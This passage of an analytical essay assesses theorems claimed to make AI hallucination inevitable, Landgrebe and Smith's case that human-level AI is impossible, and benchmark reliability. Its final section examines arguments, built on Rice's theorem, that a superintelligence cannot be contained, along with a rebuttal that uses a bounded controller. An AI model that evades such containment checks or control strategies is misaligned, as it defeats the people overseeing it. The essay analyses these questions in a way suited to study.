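They reason that a task that needs more operations than this cannot be done correctly with fewer. Their theorem is that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" on any prompt that contains a task "of complexity O(*n*³) or higher", where *n* is smaller than *N*. The work in such a task grows at least as fast as the cube of some size *n*.

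The most serious mistake is treating *N*² · *d* as the computation for a whole answer, when it covers only one pass. The model makes a new pass for every token it generates, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer. The chain-of-thought theorems depend on this fact.

Even for a single pass, the count does not support the paper's own example, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. The two tables together contain 2*n*² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2*n*² tokens. The square of that is 4*n*⁴, which is always more than *n*³. By this measure the model performs more operations than the task needs, although that does not mean it would use them correctly.

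Sikka and Sikka's proof cites the time-hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that computers can solve some problems only if given more time. The theorem does not establish whether a given task is one of those problems. For example, the standard method of matrix multiplication takes about *n*³ steps, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that large matrices can be multiplied in fewer. The theorem also concerns how running time grows across all inputs, so it does not imply that a system will fail on any particular input. A system that runs out of time can also say so instead of hallucinating an answer.

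The claim about checking is weaker still. Sikka and Sikka say that if a task takes *n*³ steps, checking the result generally takes at least as many. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample to this too. Suppose someone claims that multiplying tables *A* and *B* gives *C*.

1. Choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare.

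If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds miss an error less than once in a million cases. For tables with 1,000 rows, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the calculation.

Their other example is checking whether a claimed round trip through 20 cities is the shortest, a version of the travelling salesman problem. They count the steps needed for the crude method of comparing every route, and set aside bounds, heuristics and approximations. But a method from 1962 always finds the shortest trip by building up the best routes through ever larger groups of cities. It takes roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. An agent that can run code can use this method.

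Sikka and Sikka doubt that "reasoning" models, which write a long chain of thought, escape their limit. They argue that each pass still uses the same amount of computation, and that the permitted number of tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The first argument leaves out the number of passes. The second is correct, but a company can raise the number of tokens. They mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs the solution has 1,048,575 moves, which a program of a few lines can print. A person making one move a second would need 12 days, so a model's failure to write out the whole solution doesn't show that it falls short of people.

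The paper also concedes that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". If two models can get past the limit, so can one model that runs twice. The theorem therefore fails for agents, which run a model many times and usually give it tools. A sound version would be that a model that has to answer in a single pass cannot carry out a calculation with more steps than that pass contains.

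### A truth built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) leaves out architecture and computing resources. In its formal model, a language model is any algorithm that finishes and returns text for every prompt. A function *f* gives the one correct output for each prompt. The model learns from examples of correct outputs, and it hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one prompt wrong.

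The proof uses the same device as Turing's. It sets up a table with a row for each model, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and a column for each possible question. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on. Here is the beginning of such a table, with invented answers.

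| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. A variant of the construction makes the correct answer differ from the first model's answer on every question, from the second model's answer on every question after the first, and so on, so each model makes infinitely many errors. The list can contain every model that runs in polynomial time, and according to Xu and colleagues, all existing models do. They also apply the construction to any single computable model.

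The proof is correct, and it shows that no training procedure can learn every conceivable truth from examples. But the truth in the last row depends on what the models answer. If model 1 answers "yes" when asked whether Paris is in France, the construction makes "no" the correct answer, whereas in reality the correct answer is the same whatever the model outputs.

Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world" because the formal world is part of the real world. This follows only if the truths that people ask about include those constructed in the proof. A few real questions are like this, such as "Will you answer no to this question?" A sensible person declines to give a yes or no, but the formal model does not allow for this because it requires one correct output for every prompt, whatever the answerer does.

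The later sections of *Hallucination is Inevitable* are more careful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They also discuss systems that consult databases, search engines or calculators. Such systems receive information about the truth from outside the training examples, so Xu and colleagues call the theorem for computable models "inapplicable" to them. They mention that ChatGPT had already started using such tools, so by their own account the theorem did not cover ChatGPT when it used them.

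Other papers repeat the strong conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and describes hallucination as "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains". It presents refusal as one side of a dilemma because refusing "reveals incompleteness". A system that refuses is indeed incomplete, but it need not state falsehoods. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, also claims several proofs of inevitability, but it proposes "escape routes", one of which uses retrieval from outside sources.

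### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Errors on infinitely many inputs can still be rare. Suppose a machine picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, the number 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the machine picks one of them less than once in a million tries.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this fact to separate the number of errors from their probability. They first strengthen the diagonal theorem by constructing a single truth that makes every computable model err on infinitely many prompts. They then prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of an error as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. Both theorems hold in the same formal model. The second has three main conditions:

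- The training prompts come at random from the same distribution as the prompts that users will later enter.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data.

To know in advance how much data is enough, one also needs some information about how long prompts tend to be.

The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. It stores the question-and-answer pairs from the training data, gives the stored answer if a question comes up again, and otherwise outputs nothing. With enough data, nearly every question that users ask is already stored. The amount needed can be enormous, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character prompts even using only letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues use the method, which they do not recommend, to show that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

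That conclusion is right about the diagonal argument, but the positive theorem is no more a forecast than the negative one. Its proof requires data that nobody can collect, and real training data contain mistakes. Conclusions about actual error rates require a theorem that accounts for what the training data contain.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala took this approach in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai and Nachum's group extended it in a 2025 paper. Both papers concern base models, which are the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Developers then usually adjust the model's behaviour in a second stage, called post-training.

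Birthdays are the standard example because nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. An estimate that goes back to Turing then implies that about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays do not appear in the training text. A base model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people about as often, but it has to guess them, and only one guess in 365 will be right.

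Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the base model's error rate on such questions is at least

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of training statements, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. If *s* is 20 per cent and *N* is 100 million, the bound is about 18 per cent minus δ. If *N* is a million, the bound drops to about 8 per cent minus δ, because chance has a larger effect in small samples.

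The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. A well-trained base model has a small δ because pretraining penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to each piece of text. This penalty trains the model to guess. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty is 8.5 bits, whichever date comes next. If it puts 99 per cent on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the penalty is 15.2 bits whenever the text gives a date, which it usually does because whoever wrote the obituary knew the birthday.

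Kalai and colleagues derive the result from a more general one that links generating text to judging it. Any base model can also serve as a classifier that labels a statement "valid" if the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from correction terms like those above, the model produces invalid statements at a rate at least twice this classifier's error rate. A base model will therefore produce invalid statements where they are hard to tell apart from valid ones.

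Some of these errors come from a particular design and disappear with a better one. An n-gram model that uses only the two preceding words cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because that depends on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". It is therefore wrong at least half the time. Modern models can avoid this error because they use the whole sentence.

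These theorems are much closer to real systems than the diagonal argument, because researchers can estimate *s* and δ for a real model, but they do not make hallucination unavoidable in a product. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", and give the counterexample of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The system answers whatever these cover and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood if the database is correct. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's terms, because it responds "I don't know" far more often than such responses appear in the training text. That makes δ large, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

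A system can also avoid the problem by looking up the birthday in a reliable source, so that the model does not have to guess. Looking things up introduces errors if the source is wrong or the model misreads it, but the share of facts that appeared once in training does not determine how many of these errors occur.

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still hallucinate because of the way developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" scores zero, a model gains on average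 by answering only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. This explanation is about incentives and not about what is mathematically possible, so evidence about training and testing can support or undermine it.

### Karpowicz's trade-off

Karpowicz, who calls the comparison with Gödel a mere analogy, proves a trade-off that depends on what happens inside the model. Karpowicz pictures a language model as a group of components, each with partial knowledge, that bid in an auction to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

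- The components report what they know truthfully.
- The answer contains no more confidence than their knowledge supports.
- Every relevant component takes part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

A user might ask how trade talks between two countries ended when the model has learned only that the talks took place and what one side wanted. Inventing an agreement would satisfy the user but be false. Answering only "I don't know" would be truthful but leave out the useful things the model does know. The model could also report what it knows and say that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice too, because users may find it unsatisfying, though many would consider it the right answer.

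The theorem does not cover every question. In the auction version, the four properties conflict only when all the components compete over a fact that they all hold. In a second version, the components give probabilities, and the conflict arises only if they give different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. Suppose two components give that token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and each receives a penalty equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. Their average penalty is 0.58. If the system averages the probabilities first, to get 0.7, the penalty is only 0.51. This gap is the kind of imbalance involved in the conflict, and it disappears if both components give 0.7.

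A third version concerns the transformer itself and does not require disagreement, but it depends on a particular way of dividing the network into components and charging each one. Karpowicz acknowledges this and states that the results do not prove that "every model or every query must fail".

Karpowicz also uses "hallucination" in an unusual sense, to mean a combined answer that carries more confidence than the components supplied. Karpowicz proves that this happens, but notes that such an answer may still be correct. In the numerical example, the extra confidence was in the right token. To conclude from this theorem that models will make false statements, someone would have to show that the extra confidence makes real models wrong, and by how much.

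Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, if people specify what counts as evidence, an algorithm can check whether an answer goes beyond what that evidence implies without examining the model. This check can catch unsupported additions, such as the invented trade agreement, but a false answer can still pass if the evidence is false.

### What the measurements show

The testing company Artificial Analysis tests models' factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering. It defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

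Hallucination rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 67 points, and answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description suggests, about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right, so the model that answered the most questions correctly also had a high hallucination rate.

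The definition makes this combination possible, as three invented systems show. Each one answers 100 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot and usually guesses | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Knows less and usually declines | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| Knows almost nothing and nearly always declines | 3 | 1 | 96 | 1% |

The first row resembles Claude Fable 5.2. The last row resembles a tiny model, with about a billion parameters, that had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis.

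Other measures give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the hallucination rate as 4.2 per cent and a few hours later as 2 per cent. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate. A hallucination rate of 2 or 50 per cent means little unless the reader knows which questions were in the test and what the percentage is a share of.

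A theorem showing only that some errors are inevitable cannot explain the difference between 4 per cent and more than 50 per cent. The diagonal argument applies equally to all these models, because they are all algorithms. It also does not limit scores on a finite test, because a table of the right answers would score perfectly. The difference must come from something that varies between the models, such as how many facts they encode and how strongly their training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues' account of incentives is an explanation of this kind, although these figures alone do not confirm it.

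The best scores have also risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the top score was 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

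## Can mathematics rule out methods nobody has invented?

When a theorem limits one kind of AI system, developers can often build a different kind. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible under any design, including designs not yet invented. This is the second edition of the book, and its core argument is unchanged from the first (2022).

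Mathematics can rule out methods that nobody has invented. Turing's halting proof covers every algorithm that anyone will ever write, and Wantzel's proof about trisecting angles covers every construction with compass and unmarked ruler. Each proof defines the permitted methods exactly and shows that none of them can succeed. A proof that human-level AI is impossible would have to do the same for everything an engineer might build.

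### The argument from complex systems

The most recent version of the argument is in an essay from October, Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over their past can mislead. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
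3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce the behaviour that complex systems generate, including human intelligence.

The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the book's seven criteria for a "complex" system. Such a system changes its parts and boundaries over time, and how its parts interact depends on what they are. Several basic physical forces act on it at once. It is non-ergodic, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. Living things meet all seven criteria. A model of such a system counts as "adequate" if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand.

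The book presents its conclusion as being as strict as Turing's. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), it defines a mathematical impossibility as a problem that nobody can solve "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and gives the halting problem as the example.

### What "ergodic" means

A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*, this means that

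(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows

The left side is the average over one history, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. If four people start with $100 each and between them get every possible result of two rounds, they end up as follows:

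| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $225 |
| × 1.5 | × 0.6 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 1.5 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 0.6 | $36 |
| Average | | $110.25 |

The average grows by 5 per cent a round, because 1.5 and 0.6 average 1.05, but three of the four people have lost money. A typical player wins about as often as they lose, so they lose about 5 per cent of their wealth a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. After 100 rounds, the average across a very large number of players would be about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses would have 52 cents. A few extremely lucky people account for the difference.

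This game is non-ergodic but easy to model. Somebody who watched one player for a few dozen rounds could work out the rule and simulate the game in a few lines of code. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, non-ergodicity alone cannot be what makes those systems hard to model.

Whether a process is ergodic does not determine whether it can be predicted. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and each person draws one and tosses it forever. Each person gets heads either always or never, while the average across people is 50 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who knows what is in the box can see one toss and predict the rest of that person's tosses. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

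### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

The formal part of the essay applies this to machine learning. Developers use a system's average error on the examples they have to estimate its error on examples they have not seen. The estimate is reliable if both sets come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that when the process is non-ergodic, the distribution in use differs from the one in training, and that a good test result then "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence.

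A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. In the example with the box, the chance that a randomly chosen person's next toss is heads stays at 50 per cent forever. A program that had learned from many people's tosses that each person always gets the same result would correctly predict all of a person's tosses after seeing the first.

Human societies change, so the distribution of human behaviour changes too. A small change can raise a system's error rate only by a small amount. If a system errs in 2 per cent of cases and 5 per cent of the probability then moves to other cases, its error rate cannot exceed 7 per cent, even if it gets all of those cases wrong. Large changes leave no such guarantee, but the system may still work. Suppose a learner has seen only sums of numbers below 1,000 and now has to add ten-digit numbers. It will get every sum wrong if it memorised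 answers, but every sum right if it learned how to carry digits.

To establish impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that every possible learner fails under the changes the world actually produces. Their formulas do not address this. The formulas would also apply to a person who learns from experience, and people have no guarantee that the future will resemble their past either.

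### Known methods and possible methods

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, notes that "cannot" could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. He finds that the book asserts the second but supports it with evidence for the first. Much of that evidence is a survey of existing methods, and the book's wording often reflects this, as when it rules out modelling the nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics".

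A survey can also miss existing methods. The book names three types of logic that computers can handle, and Rapaport names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for about 40 years. For future mathematics, the book relies on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no sufficiently large revolution will happen. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. His example shows that failing to imagine the required mathematics is weak evidence against it, though it does not show that such mathematics exists. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, likewise treats its existence as an open question.

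An earlier paper shows how risky it is to infer impossibility from a survey. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no machine could master human dialogue in full generality, and that human-level AI was therefore impossible. They named three "insurmountable hurdles":

- Human dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
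- Dialogue varies so much that nobody could collect enough training data.
- Much of what speakers mean is implicit, so a machine could not learn it from their words alone.

Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the method that would overcome these hurdles, two years before the paper called them insurmountable. Language models of this type now converse on almost any subject, and they acquired most of this ability from text. Whether that is "full generality" is debatable, but current models largely pass the paper's practical test for machines that communicate, which was to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without requiring special effort from people.

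Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which they think can capture only regularities and probably has a biological basis. In the 2026 essay, they again write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with the help of algorithms. This conjecture about mathematicians and their tools may be true, but it cannot follow from mathematics alone, so the comparison with the halting problem no longer holds.

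The book contains one short deduction that would cover all future algorithms, which Simon (2024) reconstructs in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. The deduction starts from the premise that every algorithm is a combination of elementary functions. According to the book, any such combination is a model of a "logic system", meaning one that people can predict almost exactly, such as a simple machine. It concludes that no algorithm can adequately model a complex system. Simon objects that this confuses what a model consists of with what it represents, which is like assuming that a novel must be about letters because it consists of them.

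### Does a machine have to copy the organism?

An inability to model the human brain would rule out human-level AI only if such AI required a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, because neurological disease and intoxication impair that behaviour while disturbing only part of the brain. This is evidence that a brain needs its parts, but other devices may not need them. Similarly, a bird with damaged feathers flies badly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Rapaport quotes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, and compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

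Rapaport also thinks the book's argument requires a perfect model of the brain, whereas AI only has to perform within the range of human ability. People act on incomplete knowledge all the time, and a self-driving car can have fewer serious accidents than human drivers without a mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not rely on perfection. They think nobody knows how to build even an approximation of the intelligence a parrot uses to master a new situation while looking for food.

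Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that computers can partially emulate complex systems, as in weather forecasting. This concession makes the impossibility claim harder to defend as a theorem. Weather forecasts are imperfect, but people rely on them to plan harvests and flights. If partial models can be good enough for some purposes, somebody has to show why they can never be good enough for human-level performance. General facts about complex systems do not establish how accurate a model would have to be. Simon notes that physicists usually cannot solve the equations for three bodies under gravity exactly, but approximations were good enough for NASA to hit a distant asteroid with a spacecraft.

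Simon also distinguishes reproducing a particular thing from producing another thing of the same type. Meteorologists cannot predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit days from now, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Likewise, an AI system would not have to make the same choices as a particular person. No human could meet that requirement either, since nobody can reproduce everything a friend will say next year.

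The system might not even have to behave like a typical human. Simon's example is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that could not reproduce the small irregularities of human drummers. Musicians made music with it anyway. A sceptic who showed that a machine thinks differently from us would still have to show that the difference makes it less intelligent.

### Coping without a model

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", although nobody can model those processes mathematically. They call this ability intelligence. But if brains cope without an adequate model of their surroundings, the lack of such a model cannot by itself prevent a machine from coping.

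A program can be a mathematical object without being a model of its environment, so the third step of the argument, that algorithms implement mathematical models, does not block this reply. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 keeps a room warm in changing weather, within limits, although its program contains no model of the weather. Human-level intelligence requires much more than that, perhaps including some internal models, but nobody has shown that it requires adequate models of everything a person deals with.

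Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument assumes. If coping means controlling complex systems as precisely as an adequate model would allow, people do not cope with hurricanes or stock-market crashes. If it means muddling through with rules of thumb, computers might do that too, and computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never made the argument Simon criticised, and that he should stop regarding the brain as a sort of computer.

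They can reject that view of the brain, and the human comparison does not refute them if brains do something that no program can. But they would then have to identify that ability and give evidence that programs lack it. Simon points out that several of the book's criteria for complexity also seem to apply to neural networks during training. For example, their parameters keep changing, and training can end in different states depending on where it started. Complexity is therefore a doubtful way to separate brains from machines, although meeting these criteria does not make a network intelligent.

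### Two overstated arguments that human-level AI is possible

People who expect human-level AI also cite mathematics that does not prove their conclusion. One example is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved for neural networks in 1989. In a later, more general form, it covers networks that compute

*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*)

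Here *A*, *b* and *C* contain adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed continuous function that each unit in the middle layer applies to its input. If σ is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region and any ε above zero, some network of this kind stays within ε of *f* everywhere in that region.

A unit can act almost like a step, with an output that rises sharply at a chosen point. About ten such units can form a staircase that stays within roughly 0.05 of the curve *x*² between 0 and 1, and about a thousand can stay within 0.0005. Beyond 1 the staircase stays flat, so at *x* = 10 its value is still about 1, while *x*² is 100.

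A common argument holds that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so by the universal approximation theorem a large enough neural network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded region. Nor does the theorem guarantee that the network will be a practical size. With thousands of inputs, a crude approximation built from steps could need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe. Karl Weierstrass proved a similar theorem for polynomials in 1885, and nobody took it as evidence that polynomials would soon produce intelligent behaviour. The universal approximation theorem helps answer a sceptic who claims that neural networks lack the capacity to represent intelligent behaviour, but it does not show that anyone can build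 a network that behaves intelligently.

Another argument holds that a computer can match the brain's intelligence because the brain is a physical system, which a computer can simulate. It relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is stronger than the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate anything a person can by following a mechanical procedure. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems.

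Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- To use it, somebody would need the equations and the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Nobody can measure these.
- A simulated brain would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict its changing environment.

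The first two are good reasons not to treat the principle as proof that anyone can build such a machine. The computing resources required are also a problem. In general, writing down the quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid writing them all down, but it would still need an enormous number of components to represent a brain this way.

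The third objection fails because people cannot reliably predict a changing environment either. If a simulation responded to the world exactly as a person does, it would perform at a human level no matter what it failed to predict.

In making the second objection, Landgrebe and Smith also concede that a complex system's behaviour may be computable once somebody knows its equations and initial state. They claim only that nobody can obtain these. A program with human-level abilities could then exist even if nobody could find it. Van Rooij and colleagues hold a similar view, but they at least tried to prove that the search is intractable. The search also probably doesn't require a complete physical description of a brain, since evolution produced brains without one.

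### Flawed benchmarks

Others cite results instead of theorems, namely AI systems' rising scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith respond that many benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems. Leading models had reached about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data, a problem known as contamination.

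OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Since OpenAI chose problems the model had struggled with, this figure does not describe the whole benchmark. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, while contamination raises them. The audit therefore shows that the 80 per cent score was unreliable, but not whether it overstated the models' ability.

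Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to limit contamination, when it appeared in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. The figure is also too old to describe the best models of December 2026, since scores can change a great deal in a year, as they did on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall.

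They also criticise Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. This favours versions that scored well by luck, and it rewards answers that voters like over correct ones. These problems illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

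Landgrebe and Smith write that it would "be a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis", because a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent. They also concede that models still achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests that resist contamination.

But they also predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen data will show that machines cannot become intelligent, because machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Almost any prompt of a few dozen words is already such a sequence, and models answer many of these well. This year's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence against the prediction. Claude could not have copied its part of the proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

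## Do theorems show that advanced AI cannot be made safe?

Landgrebe and Smith use mathematics to argue that machines will never match people. Others expect machines to overtake people and cite theorems to argue that nobody will be able to make such machines safe. Their claims also depend on whether the theorems' conditions hold for systems people would actually build.

### Rice's theorem and the harming problem

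Most of these arguments start from Rice's theorem, which Schlereth also cited. It concerns what programs do, not how they are written. A computer can tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines by counting them, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program ever outputs the number 7.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program outputs 7. To find out whether a program *P* halts, someone could write a new program that runs *P* with its output hidden and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when *P* halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

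*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines the "harming problem" as determining whether a program *R*, given data *D* about the state of the world, will harm people. It describes a program that first runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and does something harmful only if that computation finishes. The paper proves that no checker can be right about every such program, because that checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

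Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, can run any program on any input and that its instructions include at least one harmful operation. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no algorithm can carry out such a strategy in every case.

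The words "lets it act otherwise" matter because they make it an error to stop a harmless program. A checker that blocks everything lets no harmful program through, but it is useless. A better one would let through only programs that it can prove harmless. It would let no harm through, but it would still fail the definition because it would sometimes block a harmless program. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case there will be an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but those errors could all be false alarms.

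*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, called "such containment" impossible. The 2021 version narrowed the claim to "total containment". The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, omitted the qualification.

The theorem applies to people too. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Yuan (2021) reported that Alfonseca compared the problem to controlling a human being in all circumstances. Societies cope with people whom nobody can fully predict, but this is limited reassurance about a superintelligence, which might do more damage than one person usually can.

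Alfonseca and colleagues also compare their problem with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. When they wrote, nobody had proved which program with five internal states wrote the most, and about 40 candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a proof checked by the Coq proof assistant. No algorithm can solve the busy beaver problem for every number of states, but people have now solved it for five states, which covers roughly 17 trillion programs.

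### One program with a proof attached

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge takes the dangers of AI seriously, but its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) rejects the broad reading of the theorem. It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but there is still a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, engineers only have to understand the program they are building, so they don't need a method that works for every program.

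A program that controls a heater shows how this works:

1. Ask an adviser for a temperature. The adviser can be any program, including a neural network that nobody understands.
2. If no number arrives within one second, use 18 degrees.
3. If the number is below 5, replace it with 5. If it is above 25, replace it with 25.
4. Set the heater to the result and stop.

Step 2 always produces a number, and step 3 always leaves it between 5 and 25. This proof covers every possible adviser, so nobody has to analyse the adviser. If the adviser is a universal machine that runs arbitrary programs, it may be undecidable whether it ever finishes, but the heater still stays within its limits. So the ability to run any program does not by itself make harm undecidable. The harmful action must also depend on the result of an unrestricted computation, and CSER notes that designers could avoid this.

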